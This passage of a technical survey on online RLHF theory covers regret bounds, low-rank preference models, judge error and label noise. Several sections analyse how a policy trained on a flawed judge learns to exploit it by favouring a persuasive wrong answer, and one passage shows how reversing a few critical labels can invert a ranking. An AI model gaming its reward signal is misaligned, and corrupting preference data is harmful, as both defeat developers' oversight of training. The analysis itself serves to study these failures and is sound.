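Each replacement multiplies the constant. Wu and colleagues state their theorem with a factor of exp(1/β), but *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) puts the factor at exp(9/β). The latter is about 8,100 for β = 1, 66 million for β = 0.5 and 10³⁹ for β = 0.1. A greedy learner can't lose more than 1 per round, so at β = 0.5 the bound is trivial for at least the first 66 million rounds. In Wu and colleagues' offline theorems, dropping the reward assumption raises the leading constant at β = 1 from about 120 for Bradley-Terry to about 95,000 for general preferences.

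### A low-rank preference model

Lee and colleagues remove the exponential factor by assuming more about preferences and about the data. Each response has a known list of d features φ(a), and

P(a beats b) = σ(φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b)),

where Θ is an unknown d × d matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. This property, called skew-symmetry, guarantees that the two responses' win probabilities sum to 1 and that any response ties with itself. The rank of Θ is at most 2r, and a small r means that a few kinds of comparison explain all the preferences.

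Two features are enough to produce a cycle. If A, B and C are equally spaced around a unit circle, and Θ has 0.8 and −0.8 off the diagonal and zeros on it, each response beats the next with probability 2/3. Two features can also represent Bradley-Terry. If φ(a) = (r*(a), 1) and the off-diagonal entries are 1 and −1, the score is r*(a) − r*(b). The model therefore covers both cases with r = 1, apart from a rescaling of the features.

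Lee and colleagues prove that if the learner plays the equilibrium for an estimate Θ̂, its loss in that round is at most

¼ (1/(2β) + 1) E‖(Θ − Θ̂)φ(a)‖²,

where a comes from the learner's policy. For β = 0.1, this is 1.5 times the average squared error.

The proof relies on skew-symmetry, which makes the first-order effects of errors in Θ̂ cancel when the learner's policy plays itself. An error therefore affects the loss only to the extent that the strongest opponent differs from the learner's policy, and the penalty discourages the opponent from differing much. The loss X is then at most a constant times √X times the error, plus a squared-error term, so X is at most of the order of the error squared. This argument works for any strongly convex penalty, so the fast rate doesn't depend on the special form of the KL divergence.

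To turn this into a regret bound, Lee and colleagues assume the learner has an exploration policy whose responses vary in every feature direction. The constant c measures this variation and is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ under that policy.

| Learner | Second response | Bound, ignoring constants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ye and colleagues | From the enhancer | d² log N/ε² labels |
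| Wu and colleagues, greedy | From π_ref | exp(9/β) d log(NT/δ) regret |
| Lee and colleagues, greedy | From the exploration policy | The smaller of κd⁴ log²T/(βc) and d² √(κT/c) log T regret |
| Lee and colleagues, explore then commit | From the exploration policy, then from the learned policy | The smaller of (κ/c²)√(rT/β) and (κ²rT²/c⁴)^(1/3) regret |

The symbol d stands for an eluder dimension in the first two rows and for the number of features in the greedy bound of Lee and colleagues. As before, κ measures how flat the logistic curve becomes.

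The exploration policy takes the place of a bonus. In the rare-response example, if the two responses have perpendicular features and π_ref is the exploration policy, c is 0.001, and the logarithmic bound grows by a factor of 1,000. At best, c is 1/d. With ten features, β = 0.1 and κ at its minimum of 4, neither greedy bound improves on the trivial bound T until about 100 million rounds. The explore-then-commit bounds contain no explicit power of d, but their 1/c² factor is at least d². Lee and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that developers already sample from several models and at several temperatures, which makes responses more varied.

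### Regret against a stand-in

Even when a true reward r* exists, the learner may never query it. In most of the language-model experiments described so far, a reward model or an AI judge gave the labels. The theorems still apply with that labeler's reward r̃ in place of r*, but they then guarantee low regret only as measured by r̃.

If r̃ is close to r* everywhere, the extra loss is easy to bound. Suppose |r̃(a) − r*(a)| ≤ ξ for every response. Let J̃ be the KL-regularised objective with r̃ in place of r*, and π̃ its optimal policy. The penalty is the same in both objectives, so J and J̃ differ by at most ξ for any policy. For any learned policy π,

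J(π*) − J(π) ≤ J̃(π*) − J̃(π) + 2ξ ≤ J̃(π̃) − J̃(π) + 2ξ.

Over T rounds, regret under the true reward is at most regret under the stand-in reward plus 2ξT. A learner with logarithmic regret under the stand-in reward can therefore have linear regret under the true reward.

The KL penalty gives a sharper bound when ξ is small. The policy π̃ falls short of the true optimum by at most ξ²/(2β), because an error confined to an interval of width 2ξ has a variance of at most ξ². If the learned policy falls δ short of the optimum for the stand-in, Pinsker's inequality gives

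J(π*) − J(π) ≤ (√δ + ξ/√(2β))².

With β = 0.1, ξ = 0.05 and δ = 0, the loss is at most 0.0125 per round, compared with 0.1 from the simpler bound. Over a million rounds, the smaller bound still adds up to 12,500. In the preference game, a judge whose win probabilities are wrong by at most ξ adds at most ξ to the loss in each round, since the game has value 1/2 under both the true probabilities and the judge's.

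### Why a small average error isn't enough

Developers can't check a judge on every possible text, so they usually measure its average error on a sample of responses, often from π_ref. A small average error on that sample gives much weaker protection than a small error on every text would.

Suppose π_ref gives an ordinary answer with reward 0.5 in 999 cases out of 1,000, and a persuasive but wrong answer with reward 0 in the remaining case. The judge scores the ordinary answer correctly but gives the wrong one a score of 1, so its average error under π_ref is only 0.001. The table shows the effect of training to maximise the KL-regularised objective for the judge's score.

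| β | Share of wrong answers after training | Loss in true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 12.9% | 0.065 |
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 0.478 |

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) gives an exact formula for this effect. The change in average true reward from training on r̃ is the covariance, under π_ref, between r*(a) and exp(r̃(a)/β)/Z̃, where Z̃ is the average of exp(r̃/β). An error of e in the judge's score multiplies a response's weight by exp(e/β), so halving β squares the multiplier.

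They also prove that the loss in true reward is at most a constant C times the standard deviation of r* under π_ref times the judge's root-mean-square error under π_ref. This bound is linear in the error, but C depends on β. In the example with β = 0.05, the other two factors multiply to 0.0005 while the loss is 0.478, so C must be at least 957. The trained policy also gives the wrong answer 957 times as often as π_ref does.

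A developer can estimate the covariance before training, using only responses from π_ref scored by both the judge and a more trusted evaluator. Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who used reward models as evaluators in their experiments, typically needed fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, but more when β was small. The estimate can still miss rare errors. In the example above, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 responses would include no wrong answer, which would make the judge look perfect.

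Averaging several reward models reduces errors that differ from model to model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the resulting policy's true reward approaches the ideal at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of models. Their theorem assumes that the models are correct on average, and the researchers leave shared biases to future work. If every model overrates the same persuasive answer, averaging more models doesn't remove the error.

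### Wrong labels and missing functions

People also make mistakes, and even random mistakes can bias the fitted reward. If a tenth of labels are reversed at random, a true reward gap of 1 is fitted as 0.78, and a gap of 5 as 2.1. The ranking stays the same, but in the original rare-response example, with β = 0.1, the learner would give the good response 70% of the time instead of 96%.

A learner that knows the error rate ρ can correct for it, because the observed win probability is ρ + (1 − 2ρ)P. For two evenly matched responses, the correction requires 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many when ρ is 10% and 6.25 times as many when ρ is 30%.

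Disagreement between groups has a similar effect. If 70% of raters favour a response by a gap of 5 and 30% reject it by the same gap, the pooled labels look like a mild shared preference, with a gap of 0.83. Collecting more labels makes this estimate more precise but doesn't reveal the division.

Deliberate corruption can do more damage by changing fewer labels. When both responses come from π_ref in the rare-response example, only one pair in 500 contains both the good response and the bad one. Someone who reversed only those labels would change 0.2% of the data and make the good response look worse than the bad one. A low overall error rate can therefore still lead to the wrong ranking if the errors fall on the few comparisons that determine it.

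The learner's class of reward functions can also be too simple. Suppose the best answers are of medium length, but the class contains only rewards that rise or fall steadily with length. If π_ref produces short answers, the labels favour longer ones, and the policy may move past the best length. New labels on its long answers then favour shorter ones. These labels reveal the mistake, but no function in the class can represent the true reward. Fitting only recent labels can make the policy swing between short and long answers, while pooling all the labels produces a compromise that depends on how many came from each stage.

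### Correcting the stand-in during training

Defenders of online methods reply that a flawed judge does limited harm if true feedback keeps arriving. This argument works well when the judge overrates an answer. In the example with β = 0.05, training on the judge's scores makes the policy give the persuasive wrong answer 96% of the time, so the first expert score will almost certainly reveal the error. If the expert only compares pairs of answers from the current policy, about 8% of pairs contain both kinds of answer, and the expert prefers the ordinary answer in 62% of those. About 500 pairs would be enough to identify the better answer with 95% confidence.

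Feedback on the policy's own samples is unlikely to correct a judge that underrates a rare good answer, because training makes that answer even rarer and the expert is unlikely to see it. The learner needs deliberate exploration to find it, just as it would with a perfect oracle. Repeated correction also works only if the new labels come from the expert rather than the same judge, if they carry enough weight against the old ones, and if the model being updated can represent the expert's preferences. A reward function can't represent cyclic preferences, even with perfect labels.

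Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how few expert judgements such a process needs. They trained a model against a weak judge built from the same model, then collected expert feedback on its latest outputs, updated the judge and continued training. The expert wrote detailed comments and gave a score.

In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the expert. Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 judgements and raised the scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table gives the share of this improvement that each method recovered, with the reduction in expert judgements in brackets.

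| Judge used in training | Stories | Research plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak judge, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Judge updated through its prompt | Up to 35% (50 times fewer) | Up to 35% (30 times fewer) |
| Judge fine-tuned on expert feedback, smaller budget | About 80% (up to 20 times fewer) | 100% (10 times fewer) |
| Judge fine-tuned on expert feedback, larger budget | 100% (3 times fewer) | 100% |

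Fine-tuning worked much better than changing the judge's prompt. When only the prompt was changed, nearly all the gain in the story task came before the second update, and in the research task the updates did no better than leaving the judge unchanged. Ye and Benton found that once the policy had learned to exploit the judge, the damage was hard to reverse, so they collected extra expert judgements to detect when the true score began to fall.

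The expert's comments mattered as well as the scores. A judge trained only on the expert's scores for stories failed within 200 training steps after every update, although it had as much data as the larger-budget version. In the tests with prompts, sending the expert the outputs on which the judge was most uncertain, or disagreed most with the expert, worked no better than sending random ones. This result counts against active selection, but the prompts could hold only five to ten examples, so it is weak evidence about selecting thousands of labels for fine-tuning.

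The experiments covered two tasks with one or two runs per method, and the expert was an AI model, Opus. A score of 100% therefore means that Opus rated the policy as highly as one trained directly on Opus's scores. Those scores were an imperfect target, because when Ye and Benton trained on them for longer, the policy's outputs lost their variety, and they had to choose a stopping point by hand.
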